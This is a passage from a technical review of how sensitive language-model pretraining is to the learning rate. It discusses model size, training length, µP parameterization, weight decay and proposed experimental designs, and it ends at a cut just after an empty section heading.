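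The convex bounds also suggest that the valley is steeper at a constant rate than with linear decay. For the final parameters, rather than an average over the run, Bu and colleagues give a best excess of x₀G√(ln K/K) at a constant rate and 2x₀G/√K with linear decay. At 100,000 steps, the first is 1.7 times the second. A given error in the learning rate adds the same fraction of the best excess in both cases, so the constant-rate valley is also 1.7 times as steep. However, these bounds are upper limits rather than predicted losses, and Filatov and colleagues' measurements suggest a slight difference in the opposite direction.

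### The edge that training length does not move

On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges when η exceeds 2/λmax, where λmax is the largest curvature. This limit does not depend on the number of steps, but longer runs make it easier to see in a sweep. At a rate half a percent above the limit, the excess loss in the steepest direction grows about 7-fold in 100 steps and about 400-million-fold in 1,000.

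Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that, under full-batch gradient descent, the largest curvature of a neural network's loss tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. It then hovers there, at the "edge of stability", while the loss keeps falling unevenly. Training can therefore remain stable by staying in regions where the loss is less sharply curved, so the initial curvature does not determine the highest learning rate at which a network can train. Whether training reaches such regions or diverges depends on width, depth and normalization, as the sweeps described earlier also suggest. Extra tokens do not reliably prevent divergence.

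Warm-up can reduce the harm from a peak learning rate near the edge. At a peak rate η, the error shrinks slowly in a direction whose curvature λ is just below 2/η, because each step overshoots the minimum and lands almost as far away on the other side. But during warm-up the rate passes through 1/λ, where a single step removes almost all of the error in that direction. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) uses this to explain why a longer warm-up works better at higher peak rates. If the peak rate is beyond the edge, a longer warm-up shrinks the error further before it starts to grow, so a run of a given length may finish before the growth becomes visible.

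Whether the best rate lies close to the edge depends largely on noise. Bietti, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer for Gradient Descent in Sketched Linear Regression*, prove that in a linear model trained by gradient descent, the best rate approaches the edge as width and training length grow together. With noise and a constant rate, it moves away from the edge as K^(−s/(s+1)). Bordelon and Mori find that with noise and a well-chosen decay, the best rate can do either. On hard tasks, where the unlearned part shrinks slowly, the best schedule stays at the stability limit for most of the run. Loss then falls gently as the rate rises toward the limit and climbs sharply beyond it, so a developer who aims for the lowest loss has no margin for error on the high side.

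### Where the models fail

None of these models fully describes training a transformer with AdamW. Bordelon and Mori note that their theory covers linear models trained with SGD and does not capture Adam. Shulgin and colleagues assume a constant learning rate, no weight decay and a fixed model size.

AdamW moves a parameter by at most about η per step, whatever the curvature, so covering a distance of 1 in K steps requires a learning rate of at least about 1/K. The lowest usable rate is therefore still inversely proportional to the number of steps, as saturation predicts. Unlike steps in plain gradient descent, AdamW's steps do not shrink with the gradient near the minimum, so settling there depends more on learning rate decay.

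Normalization adds a feedback effect that the simple models lack. When it directly follows a layer, as QK norm follows the query and key layers, the overall size of that layer's weights doesn't affect the output, so the effect of a step depends on its size relative to the weights. A high learning rate tends to enlarge the weights, which makes later steps relatively smaller. This may be one reason transformers with QK norm can train at a wide range of learning rates.

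The duration formula gets the shape of the valley about right but not its depth. Bu and colleagues fitted a/(ηK) + bη plus a constant to the losses of language models trained with AdamW, and it explained at least 95 percent of the variance. At a single training length, however, the constant can absorb any part of the loss that does not depend on the learning rate. Their fits across training lengths test the formula more strictly. For a model with 279 million parameters, the part of the loss that shrinks with training is 32,900/√(tokens), or 0.38 at 7.4 billion tokens. If all of it responded to the learning rate as the formula requires, a learning rate wrong by a factor of two would raise the loss by a quarter of that, about 0.1. Fong and colleagues' shared curvature, which includes a model with 219 million parameters trained on 7.4 billion tokens, gives an increase of 0.009.

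The formula therefore overstates the penalty about tenfold. Using s = 0.3 would lower the prediction to about 0.03, which is still three times too high. Most of a language model's gain from longer training seems to depend only weakly on the learning rate, so the theory predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

Even the direction of the effect is uncertain over short ranges of training length. Quadrupling the number of steps should halve the duration penalty, but Wortsman and colleagues saw no such effect. Their capped average is a weak test of it, though.

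### Predictions for the two designs

The conjecture relies on saturation, but saturation alone does not explain why sensitivity fell with model size in the proportional study. The larger models in that study trained for longer, which can explain the fall. Instability can explain the rise in sensitivity in the fixed-budget study, even without saturation.

Training one model for different lengths distinguishes instability from saturation and duration. Distinguishing the last two from each other requires repeating the experiment at several model sizes, because saturation should flatten a small model's curve after far fewer tokens than a large model's.

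| Mechanism | Larger models, fixed token budget | Larger models, proportional token budget | Same model, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | More sensitive to low rates | Roughly unchanged | Less sensitive to low rates, soonest in small models |
| Duration | Roughly unchanged | Less sensitive; penalty falls as N^(−1/2) if s = 1 and batch size is fixed | Less sensitive on both sides of the optimum, at every size |
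| Instability | Stability limit falls unless architecture or parameterization compensates | Same, with more steps in which to diverge | Stability limit stays put or falls |

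## Experiments that change only the length of training

Training a model for longer raises its tokens per parameter without changing its size. If small models look robust to the learning rate because they trained for so long, the curve of loss against learning rate should flatten as training continues. Filatov and colleagues tested this in *Time Transfer*.

### The penalty falls as training continues

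The team trained 24-layer transformers on C4, using AdamW without weight decay. They ran full sweeps at three widths, with 32 million, 101 million and 354 million parameters, combining up to 11 learning rates with six batch sizes. Training budgets ranged from 1 billion to 275 billion tokens.

The learning rate stayed constant after a very short warm-up, so the team could measure the loss for every token budget in one run by evaluating the model as it reached each budget. This roughly halved the compute. It also means the curves for different budgets come from the same runs, with the same random seeds.

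They compared loss profiles at 2.1 billion, 8.6 billion and 34 billion tokens for the smallest and largest of the three models. A learning rate that was wrong by a given factor raised the loss less in longer training, and the excess loss fell by up to half for each fourfold increase in tokens. If it halved each time, an error that adds 0.04 to the loss at 2.1 billion tokens would add 0.01 at 34 billion.

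The decline was clearest with batches of 1 million and 4 million tokens. With batches of 262,000 tokens, it was weaker in the larger model, and in the smaller model the two sides of the valley behaved differently. By 34 billion tokens, the profiles for all three batch sizes looked about the same.

Halving the penalty with four times the tokens matches the simplest form of the duration mechanism. But saturation also makes a model less sensitive over time, so it matters which model's sensitivity fell most. The 354-million-parameter model went from 6 to 97 tokens per parameter, and the 32-million-parameter model from 67 to 1,070. Sensitivity fell more in the larger model, even though it started at less than a third of the compute-optimal ratio. Saturation cannot explain the decline in a model that far from convergence.

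The same observation also leaves some room for the conjecture. The two models ended up about equally sensitive, but the larger one had improved more, so it was probably the more sensitive of the two at 2.1 billion tokens, as in Wortsman and colleagues' sweep. The small model's learning-rate curve may have flattened before the first measurement.

### One curve from 32 million to 5 billion parameters

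Filatov and colleagues also compared models of different widths at a fixed budget of 34 billion tokens. They added two larger models for this comparison and used µP to adjust the settings as width changed.

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Learning rates tested |
|---|---|---|
| 32 million | 1,070 | 11 |
| 101 million | 340 | 11 |
| 354 million | 97 | 11 |
| 1.3 billion | 26 | 3 |
| 5 billion | 7 | 3 |

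The shape of the loss profiles did not differ significantly across this range, although the smallest model had about 150 times as many tokens per parameter as the largest.

This is hard to explain if tokens per parameter control the shape of the curve. The 32-million-parameter model had 11 times as many tokens per parameter as the 354-million-parameter one, so under saturation its valley should have extended much further toward low learning rates. The duration mechanism predicts similar curves for models with equal budgets. Together with the decline over time, the result supports duration and is evidence against saturation as the full explanation.

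There is less evidence for the two largest models, because the team tried only three learning rates and one batch size for each. The 5-billion-parameter model used batches of 16.8 million tokens, so it trained for only 2,048 steps. Changing the random seed alone can shift the best learning rate by a factor of two, and three learning rates are too few to average out much of this variation.

The comparison also covers only increases in width. All five models had 24 layers, and Wortsman and colleagues had found that sensitivity rises faster with depth than with width. The use of µP probably limits the comparison less. µP is identical to the standard parameterization at its reference width, and when the team repeated the sweeps with a different reference width, the best learning rate moved by a factor of two but the shape of the profile stayed the same.

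*Let's Scale Step by Step* reports a similar result for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. The proxy had 1.8 billion active parameters, and the target was twice as wide and had 3.8 billion. Under µP, parabolas fitted to loss against learning rate had nearly the same curvature in both models at each token budget up to 100 billion. Each fit used only four learning rates, but the losses from an additional rate, 0.002, fell on the fitted curves. The models differ by only about a factor of two in tokens per parameter, so this test would detect only a strong effect of that ratio.

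### What a constant rate and growing weights may hide

A constant learning rate makes saturation harder to see, because noise keeps even a fully trained model's loss above its floor by an amount that depends on the rate. In Wortsman and colleagues' runs, decaying the learning rate removed much of this noise, so their small models could have ended near the same floor from many different peak rates, which an experiment at constant rates would not show.

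Decay slightly raised sensitivity in *Time Transfer*, but *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (Filatov, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that it made a 69-million-parameter model less sensitive. The optimizer may explain the difference, because the later study used Scion, which fixes the size of each update.

The lack of weight decay could also flatten the curve in longer runs, for a reason unrelated to convergence. Without weight decay, weights tend to grow throughout training, which makes later steps smaller relative to the weights. In the Scion experiments, Filatov and colleagues found that the output layer's weights grew with the number of steps and were larger at higher learning rates. If the same happened in the AdamW runs, this growth would partly offset high learning rates in long training, and the resulting flattening might disappear in a recipe with weight decay.

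### Halving and doubling the original runs

Wortsman and colleagues repeated their sweep with 50,000 and 200,000 training steps instead of 100,000. Neither change meaningfully affected the capped average, and the shape of the curves changed little.

This is at most weak evidence against the conjecture. The smallest model, with 2.4 million parameters, received about 2,700 tokens per parameter in the shortest runs and 10,900 in the longest. If its curve was already flat after 50,000 steps, further training could hardly flatten it more, even if the conjecture is true.

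A model with 1.2 billion parameters would be more informative, because these run lengths give it 5.5 to 22 tokens per parameter. But that range is only fourfold, so the duration mechanism would at most halve the penalty. For models that train stably, that would change the capped average by only a few hundredths, far less than a single diverged run does. A change that small is also hard to see on a plot scaled to include diverged runs.

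The result is still informative, because at learning rates at least a factor of ten from the best, the excess loss can reach several tenths, and halving it should be visible. Weight decay may explain why no such change appeared. Old weight values faded over roughly 10,000 steps, and even the shortest runs lasted five times as long, so the weights may have stopped growing well before the end. Extra steps would then make less difference than in runs without weight decay.

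### Five budgets for one model

The sweep in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* avoids the problem of growing weights because its optimizer, MuonH, rescales each main weight matrix to its original size after every step. The team trained a 208-million-parameter model at eight peak learning rates, from 0.004 to 0.018, on each of five token budgets. In every run, the learning rate fell linearly to a tenth of its peak.

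The paper plots all five curves but gives numbers only for the bottom of each. The last two columns below follow from those numbers.

| Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Lowest loss | Distance above estimated floor | Rates tested, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.4 billion | 50 | 2.474 | 0.23 | 0.26 to 1.2 |
| 20.8 billion | 100 | 2.419 | 0.18 | 0.33 to 1.5 |
| 41.6 billion | 200 | 2.377 | 0.13 | 0.42 to 1.9 |
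| 83.2 billion | 400 | 2.346 | 0.10 | 0.52 to 2.3 |
| 166.4 billion | 800 | 2.321 | 0.08 | 0.63 to 2.8 |

Successive doublings of the budget lowered the loss by 0.055, 0.042, 0.032 and 0.024, so each gain was about three-quarters of the one before. If this pattern continues, the loss will level off near 2.24, the estimated floor. At 800 tokens per parameter, the loss is still falling along a power law, with no sign of the faster, exponential approach to the floor that saturation requires.

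Much smaller models also keep improving for a long time. Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, trained models with 0.25 million to 5 million parameters, not counting the embedding layer, on simple synthetic stories. The best loss of their smallest model fell from 2.144 at about 530 tokens per parameter to 2.027 at about 2,100. The small models in the fixed-budget study may therefore not have been "trained to convergence", but the conjecture requires only that the remaining differences in loss between learning rates be small.

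For the shortest budget, the hypersphere paper also tabulates the losses at individual learning rates. They give a curvature of about 0.05, so missing the best rate by a factor of two costs about 0.026. This is two to three times as steep as the AdamW estimates from Porian's and Fong's teams, though with a different optimizer. What happens to the curvature by 166.4 billion tokens depends on what controls it:

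- If it does not change with training length, it stays at 0.05.
- If it shrinks in proportion to the distance from the floor, it falls to about 0.017.
- If it halves with each fourfold increase in tokens, as in the strongest cases in *Time Transfer*, it falls to about 0.013.

Eight losses per budget would be enough to distinguish the first case from the other two, so publishing the points behind the plot would take little effort and help answer the question.

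Even then, the comparison would be flawed, because the best learning rate falls as the token budget grows while the tested range stays the same. At 10.4 billion tokens, nearly all the tested rates are below the best one, and at 166.4 billion most are above it. The shortest and longest runs therefore mostly cover opposite sides of the curve of loss against learning rate, which is usually not symmetric.

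### Larger models that are far from convergence

The same paper includes a sweep in which five models of increasing width and depth each trained on 10.4 billion tokens, and none came close to convergence. With Depth-µP, an extension of µP to deeper models, the best learning rate stayed between 0.014 and 0.016.

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Excess loss at 0.004 | Excess loss at 0.008 | Excess loss at 0.020 |
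|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 million | 50 | 0.095 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| 570 million | 18 | 0.122 | 0.032 | 0.006 |
| 1.24 billion | 8 | 0.134 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| 2.31 billion | 4.5 | 0.140 | 0.042 | 0.019 |
| 3.90 billion | 2.7 | 0.140 | 0.040 | 0.020 |

Larger models are more sensitive to the learning rate on both sides of the optimum, as Wortsman and colleagues found. The smallest model's loss was still 0.23 above its estimated floor, so convergence cannot explain why it looked robust. Depth may explain the difference in sensitivity, because these models grew from 8 to 24 layers as they got wider, while the models in *Time Transfer* all had 24 layers and showed no trend with size.

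The rise is modest, however. The penalty for setting the learning rate too low grew by half to three-quarters as the model became 19 times larger, with nearly all of the increase below 1.3 billion parameters. The penalty for setting it too high more than tripled, but from a very small value.

### A design that separates size from training length

To settle the matter, researchers would need to vary model size and tokens per parameter independently, keeping the schedule and measure the same. The closest existing data at a useful scale come from *Predictable Scale* (2025), for which Li, Zheng and colleagues trained about 3,700 models, using nearly a million GPU hours, to fit formulas for the best learning rate and batch size. Their main grid draws on seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters and five budgets from 2 billion to 100 billion tokens. They describe a stable plateau around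 the optimum and promised to release all the losses, which would let anyone measure how the plateau's width changes.

Their schedule would complicate the analysis because every run had 2,000 steps of warm-up, regardless of its length. With a batch of about half a million tokens, warm-up takes up half of a 2-billion-token run but only 1 percent of a 100-billion-token run. Since a longer warm-up tends to lower sensitivity, the short runs may look more robust than they should.

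Romanyukov and colleagues made warm-up the same share of every run, covered 29 combinations of model size and training budget, and published their logs. However, their models are tiny, and every run used the same random seed. They fitted a quadratic surface to the losses for each combination but tabulated only its lowest point. Li and colleagues' formula set the learning rate about four times too high for these models. In the first 12 combinations, the formula's recommended settings, including batch size, raised the loss by a median of 3.6 percent, which gives a rough idea of how much a learning rate that far off raises the loss.

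A cleaner experiment could use four sizes and four ratios, each a factor of four apart. The entries show the token budgets.

| Parameters | 20 tokens per parameter | 80 | 320 | 1,280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.2 billion | 0.8 billion | 3.2 billion | 12.8 billion |
| 40 million | 0.8 billion | 3.2 billion | 12.8 billion | 51 billion |
| 160 million | 3.2 billion | 12.8 billion | 51 billion | 205 billion |
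| 640 million | 12.8 billion | 51 billion | 205 billion | omitted |

This grid contains both original designs. Each column is a proportional-budget sweep, and each diagonal running up to the right is a fixed-budget sweep. Each row changes only the length of training. If tokens per parameter control the shape of the loss curve, the curves within each column should match. If total training length controls it, the curves along each diagonal should match. If neither set matches, size has an effect of its own. Repeating part of the grid with depth held constant would then show whether extra layers cause that effect.

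Every run should use the same batch size, so that the number of steps grows with the number of tokens. Because the decline in *Time Transfer* depended on batch size, a few cells should be repeated with a larger one. Warm-up and decay should each take up a fixed share of every run. Some cells should also be repeated without weight decay, to check whether growing weights flatten the curve. The vocabulary should be small, because otherwise the embedding and output layers would hold most of the parameters in the smallest models, making "tokens per parameter" ambiguous.

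The experiment would test each cell at nine learning rates, each double the last, from a sixteenth of the cell's best rate to 16 times it. That range is wide enough to report the curvature and the stability limit separately. With three seeds per rate and random variation of 0.003 between runs, a curvature fitted to the middle five rates would have a standard error of about 0.001. The curvature is typically near 0.02, so even a 25% change would be detectable.

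The 15 cells would take about 3.5 × 10²² operations in total, before any repeats. Li and colleagues used about twice as many for a single combination, in which they trained 120 models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each.

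## Experiments on carrying the learning rate across model widths

µP is meant to keep the best learning rate the same as a model gets wider. That would fix the bottom of the loss curve in place, but the sides could still get steeper or flatter.

### How µP treats each layer

The width n is the number of entries in the vectors that a model's layers pass to one another. Each output of a hidden layer is a sum of n terms:

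h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The size of this sum depends on whether its terms have the same sign. If n terms of size 1 have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about √n in size. If they all have the same sign, its size is n. Going from 256 to 1,024 inputs therefore doubles the random sum, from about 16 to about 32, but quadruples the same-sign sum, from 256 to 1,024.

Before training, the weights are random, so their typical size has to shrink as 1/√n as the width n grows to keep the outputs the same size. The gradient is built from the layer's own inputs, so the updates are not random. µP assumes full alignment, meaning that the terms of an update all push the output the same way. Under this assumption, the updates have to shrink as 1/n. Since an AdamW step is about as large as the learning rate, the hidden layers' learning rate has to shrink as 1/n too.

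The embedding layer only looks up one vector per token, without summing over n terms, so its learning rate can stay the same at every width. The same is true of the learned factors in layer normalization, which multiply each entry separately.

Kalra and Barkeshli write µP and the standard parameterization in a common form, which shows that the two parameterizations differ in only four places.

| | Standard | µP |
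|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, hidden and output layers | 1/n | 1/n |
| Learning rate, embedding layer | 1/n | constant |
| Learning rate, layer normalization | 1/n | constant |
| Initial variance, hidden layers | 1/n | 1/n |
| Initial variance, output layer | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Divisor of the attention logits | √d | d |

Under the standard parameterization, developers ordinarily use one learning rate for all layers and tune it at each model size. Writing that rate with a factor of 1/n relabels the axis but doesn't change the shape of the curve. The last two changes in µP guard against alignment that may develop during training between the output weights and their input vectors, and between queries and keys.

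Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived µP in 2021 to study how very wide networks learn. Yang, Hu and colleagues then proposed using it to transfer settings tuned on a small model to a large one, without tuning the large one. They had theoretical grounds for this only across widths. For depth, batch size and training length, they relied on experiments with transformers. They listed weight decay among the settings that do not carry over.

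The derivation assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed while the width grows without limit, that updates align fully with the activations, and that the dataset does not grow. Large training runs violate all three assumptions. Models train for far more steps than they have units of width, and the gap widens with model size when the token budget is proportional to the number of parameters. The number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the width, so a model twice as wide takes about four times as many steps at the same batch size.

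Even where the assumptions hold, stable updates do not guarantee a stable best learning rate. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) shows that the best rate converges to a non-zero constant as width grows under µP, but not under the standard parameterization. According to Kalra and Barkeshli, the proof covers linear networks whose input and output layers do not train. *A Large-Scale Exploration of μ-Transfer* (2024) tested µP more broadly, on transformers with up to 10 billion parameters and training budgets of up to 190 billion tokens, and found that it worked as intended in most of the important cases but not all.

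### A formula for the whole curve

Kalra and Barkeshli wanted to measure how well a learning rate carries over, including what happens when the developer gets it slightly wrong. They describe the final loss at width n with three power laws, where ν is again the base-2 logarithm of the learning rate:

- The lowest loss is L*(n) = L*(∞) + A·n^(−α), so α shows how fast the loss improves with width.
- The best log learning rate is ν*(n) = ν*(∞) + B·n^(−β), so β shows how fast the optimum settles.
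- The curvature is H(n) = C·n^γ. A positive γ means that the valley gets steeper as the model gets wider, and a negative γ means that it gets flatter.

A, B and C are constants. Putting the three together gives

L(ν, n) = L*(∞) + A·n^(−α) + ½C·n^γ·(ν − ν*(n))²

They then rescale both axes. They divide the loss by the part that extra width can still remove, A·n^(−α), and the learning-rate error by the distance the optimum still has to travel, B·n^(−β). The curvature of the rescaled curve is proportional to n^κ, with

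κ = α − 2β + γ

They call κ the transfer robustness exponent. If κ is negative, the rescaled valley flattens with width and the learning rate carries over robustly, whereas the valley sharpens if κ is positive.

The two cases below use invented numbers and differ only in β. In both, α is 0.5 and γ is 0, so the curvature stays at 0.02.

| | Width 256 | Width 2,048, β = 1 | Width 2,048, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
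| κ | | −1.5 | 0.3 |
| Loss that extra width can still remove | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Distance the optimum still has to travel, in doublings | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Cost of an error as large as that distance | 0.6% | 0.03% | 1.2% |
| Cost of an error of one doubling | 1.0% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The loss added by a learning rate error is measured here as a share of the loss that extra width can still remove. If the error matches the optimum's remaining drift, this share becomes negligible in the wider model when κ is −1.5, but doubles when κ is 0.3. If the learning rate instead misses the optimum by a factor of two, the share is the same for both values of κ and larger than at width 256. For an error of fixed size, the share grows as n^(α+γ) and does not depend on β.

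So κ is mainly useful for judging whether a developer can extrapolate from an optimum that is still drifting. It doesn't quite measure how much a wrong setting hurts performance. If γ is zero, κ is negative or zero when α ≤ 2β. This is the condition for "fast" transfer in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025), which shows with synthetic examples that an optimum can converge as width grows, but too slowly to save much computing. It conjectures that useful transfer needs a few dominant directions of training that behave the same at every width and largely determine the best setting, while extra width improves the rest.

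### Sixteen ways from the standard parameterization to µP

To find out which of µP's four changes matters, Kalra and Barkeshli tested every combination of them, 16 parameterizations in all. They trained 12-layer GPT-style models between 128 and 2,048 wide, with up to about a billion parameters, on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. For each parameterization, they swept 20 learning rates, eight weight decay strengths and eight widths, then repeated the sweep with a different way of setting the token budget. This took about 41,000 runs, each with a single random seed.

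The main sweep trained every model for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each. That is about 4,400 tokens per parameter at the smallest width and 17 at the largest, not counting parameters in the embedding and output layers, so the design closely resembles that of Wortsman and colleagues.

Most of the difference between the standard parameterization and µP came from the embedding layer's learning rate. With the standard parameterization, the loss curves were noisy because training was unstable near the best learning rate, and the formula's prediction error was about three times as large as with µP. Keeping the embedding layer's learning rate constant as width increased, as µP does, removed the instability and gave results that matched µP's on all three of the study's measures: prediction error, κ, and the loss that very wide models approach. Making the opposite change to µP brought the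 instability back.

Surprisingly, training the embedding layer too slowly makes a model unstable. The researchers checked this by switching that layer's learning rate partway through training. Lowering it early in a µP run left the final loss 0.1 to 0.2 higher, even after thousands of further steps, and raising it early in a standard run eliminated the instabilities.

The other changes had smaller or stranger effects:

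- **Output layer:** Its initial variance hardly mattered, probably because warm-up moves training away from the sharply curved regions that a large initial variance creates.
- **Layer normalization:** Adding µP's higher learning rate to the standard parameterization made the prediction error about ten times as large, yet gave the best loss of all at large widths. Removing it from µP changed almost nothing.
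- **Attention:** Changing the divisor of the attention logits, in either direction, turned κ from clearly negative to positive.

| Parameterization | κ |
|---|---|
| Standard | −3.505 |
| µP | −2.640 |
| Standard, with µP's attention divisor | 0.509 |
| µP, with the standard attention divisor | 0.881 |

By this measure, the learning rate carries over across widths more robustly with the standard parameterization than with µP. The researchers conclude that the standard parameterization has what it needs for this transfer, but that instability makes it unreliable.

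The attention result deserves some suspicion. All the models had heads of 64 entries and grew wider by adding heads, so the two divisors were 8 and 64 at every width. Swapping them changes the attention logits by a factor of eight regardless of width, and the researchers do not explain why this changes κ so much.

### What κ leaves out

The large negative values come mostly from β. When the optimum barely moves with width, a β near zero fits the data about as well as a very large one. For µP, Kalra and Barkeshli chose the large value and capped every exponent at 2 to keep the results comparable. If µP's β is at the cap, then α + γ = −2.64 + 4 = 1.36. For µP with the standard attention divisor, they judged a small β to be genuine, so α + γ is at least 0.88.

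The relative penalty for missing the optimal learning rate by a factor of two could therefore grow with width about equally fast in both cases, even though one κ is strongly negative and the other is positive. The difference in sign would then reflect how quickly each optimum converges as width increases.

A positive α + γ also does not prove that the valley gets steeper. In a sweep with a fixed number of steps, L*(∞) is the loss of an infinitely wide model trained on the same 10 billion tokens, so the removable loss shrinks toward zero as models grow. Any constant penalty therefore becomes a growing share of the removable loss. That share does not measure the fraction of compute wasted, because more data would lower the loss further.

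Knowing the exponent γ would settle the matter. The researchers plot the curvature at each width, but the text reports κ, not γ. Since α cannot be negative and β cannot exceed 2, the published values imply only that γ is below 1.36 for µP and below 0.50 for the standard parameterization, so γ could be positive or negative.

Their curvature also reflects a wide range of learning rates. They fitted parabolas to every run whose loss was at most 1.35 times the best, so with a best loss of 3, the fit included losses of up to 4.05. Missing the best learning rate by a factor of two adds about 0.01 to the loss, and the shape of the curve that close to the optimum has little influence on such a fit.

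### The two token budgets in one codebase

In the second half of the grid, Kalra and Barkeshli trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter, as Porian and colleagues did. Kalra and Barkeshli are therefore the only researchers discussed so far who ran both designs with the same architecture, data and optimizer. However, they reduced the batch size to about 0.25 million tokens for the second design so that the small models would take enough steps.

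| | Same number of steps | 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| κ without weight decay | mostly negative | mostly negative |
| κ as weight decay gets stronger | mostly negative, no clear trend | rises sharply, to about 0 |
| Loss that very wide models approach, compared with the best parameterization | about 0.01 higher with little decay, about 1 higher with strong decay | nearly equal, except in two unstable parameterizations |
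| Prediction error | improves with some decay | similar |

If κ measured sensitivity in the sense of the original disagreement, it should have been positive in the left column and negative in the right. Without weight decay, it was mostly negative in both. This does not refute either study, because κ depends heavily on how fast the optimum settles. But the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two designs does not resolve the disagreement.

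The effect of weight decay in the right-hand column plausibly arises because wider models train for more steps. µP's usual rule keeps ηλ constant, so each step removes the same share of the weights at every width. But with a proportional budget, a model four times as wide takes about 16 times as many steps. If decay removes 10 percent of the starting weights over the narrow model's run, it removes about 80 percent over the wide one's. With ηλ held constant, the best learning rate drifted downward as the models got wider. A slow drift means a small β, which raises κ whether or not the curvature changes.

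The researchers also tried making ηλ shrink as 1/n², which keeps the total decay over a run roughly the same. The optimum drifted much less, but the shape of the curves around it now changed with width, so the effect of missing the optimum depended on width too. They do not say whether the curves became steeper or flatter, and they caution that nothing in theory requires the total decay to be constant.

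### Weight decay takes over from µP

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, argue that µP's learning-rate rule is right only for the start of training. They look at the relative update, the size of a step divided by the size of the weights it changes.

AdamW's steps make the weights grow and weight decay makes them shrink, until the two effects balance. The size of the weights is then proportional to √(η/λ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. Each step is proportional to η, so its size relative to the weights is proportional to √(ηλ). Once the two effects balance, only the product ηλ matters.

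Suppose a model becomes 16 times as wide and µP divides the hidden layers' learning rate by 16. If the weight decay coefficient λ stays the same, the relative updates end up a quarter as large. If λ rises 16-fold, so that the change in learning rate doesn't affect decay, they end up the same size as in the narrow model.

µP's theory calls for the smaller updates, because it assumes that a given relative update changes the output of a wider layer more. In the team's runs with LLaMA-style language models, this was true only briefly. The effect of a relative update soon became about the same at every width, so the wide model needed relative updates as large as the narrow model's. In a test on models up to 2,048 wide, with a billion parameters at that width and 20 billion training tokens, the best learning rate carried over well with independent weight decay and poorly with the standard kind.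 Without any decay, the result was in between.

The assumption probably fails because the batches are so large. A token's own contribution to an update aligns perfectly with that token's input. Every other token in the batch contributes a random change that is weaker by a factor of √n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. But the random changes from B tokens together are about √B times as large as one of them, so they dominate when B is much larger than n. These runs had about a million tokens per batch and layers with at most about 6,000 inputs.

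µP's lower learning rate still helps early on, when it acts as an extra warm-up. For a model 16 times as wide, the relative updates start at a sixteenth of the size they would have without µP and gradually catch up. The team could often replace µP with an additional, exponentially rising warm-up, though this needed some tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. Simply lengthening the linear warm-up to half of training did not work as well.

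A side experiment by Kosson and colleagues supports the earlier suspicion that growing weights flattened the curves in *Time Transfer*, which used no weight decay. Without decay, higher learning rates produce both larger steps and larger weights. These effects roughly cancel, so late in training the size of the updates relative to the weights hardly depends on the peak learning rate. They suggest that this is why the loss seemed less sensitive to the learning rate in their runs without decay, although the best loss was slightly worse.

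These findings seem to clash with those of Kalra and Barkeshli because the two teams varied different things. Kalra and Barkeshli found that some parameterizations carried the learning rate over reliably without weight decay, and that decay could not fix the unstable ones. All 16 of their parameterizations lower the hidden layers' learning rate as 1/n, and they scale weight decay the way Kosson's team recommends. Their experiments show which further changes matter once a developer has made those choices. Kosson's team applied µP's scaling only to the hidden and output layers, so they avoided the problem that Kalra and Barkeshli identified, which was slowing down the embedding layer in wider models.

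### Why one learning rate for all layers works at all

Most developers who tune a single learning rate for all layers find that the best value falls more slowly than 1/n as the width n grows, often as about 1/√n. Older theory predicted that very wide networks would become unstable if the learning rate fell more slowly than 1/n. Haas and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to the loss function.

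At rates above 1/n, the output logits grow without limit as width increases. With a squared-error loss, this growth feeds back into the gradients and training collapses. A language model's loss depends on the logits only through the softmax, which gives probabilities between 0 and 1, so the gradients stay bounded. Training therefore becomes unstable only when the hidden layers do, which sets the 1/√n limit.

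They also found that the stability limit often determines the best learning rate, particularly in transformers. If the optimum in each model sits just below the limit, both fall as width grows, and a rate slightly above the optimum risks instability at every size. Developers could then use a proxy to predict the target's optimum through the 1/√n rule, but reusing the proxy's rate without that correction would exceed the target's limit.

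Haas and colleagues disagree with Kosson's team about alignment, having found that it declines during training but hardly depends on width, even after about 2,000 batches. Kosson's team suggest that the conclusions differ because Kosson's team measured the latest update, while Haas's team measured the total change since the start of training. Combining the standard initialization with µP-style learning rates carries the best rate over well on language data, but Haas's team also report that it fails to do so on image datasets.

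### A regime where the optimum jumps

*Learning Rates Do Not Transfer Across Double Descent* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) describes a case where µP fails even at its main purpose, keeping the best learning rate the same across model widths. In double descent, a model's error on new data falls as the model grows, rises again around the size at which the model can just fit all its training data, and then falls a second time. The learning rate that gave the best test performance was fairly consistent among models too small to fit their data and among models more than large enough to fit it, but it changed sharply between the two groups.

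A proxy on one side of the transition is therefore a poor guide to a target on the other side. Weight decay and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples) each made the learning rate carry over more reliably, but through different mechanisms.

The problem is less likely to arise in ordinary pretraining, because language models usually see most of their text only once and rarely come close to fitting all of it exactly. It could matter more when a developer repeats a small dataset many times, because the large model may then memorize text that the proxy cannot.

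### Whether a fixed optimum means a fixed cost

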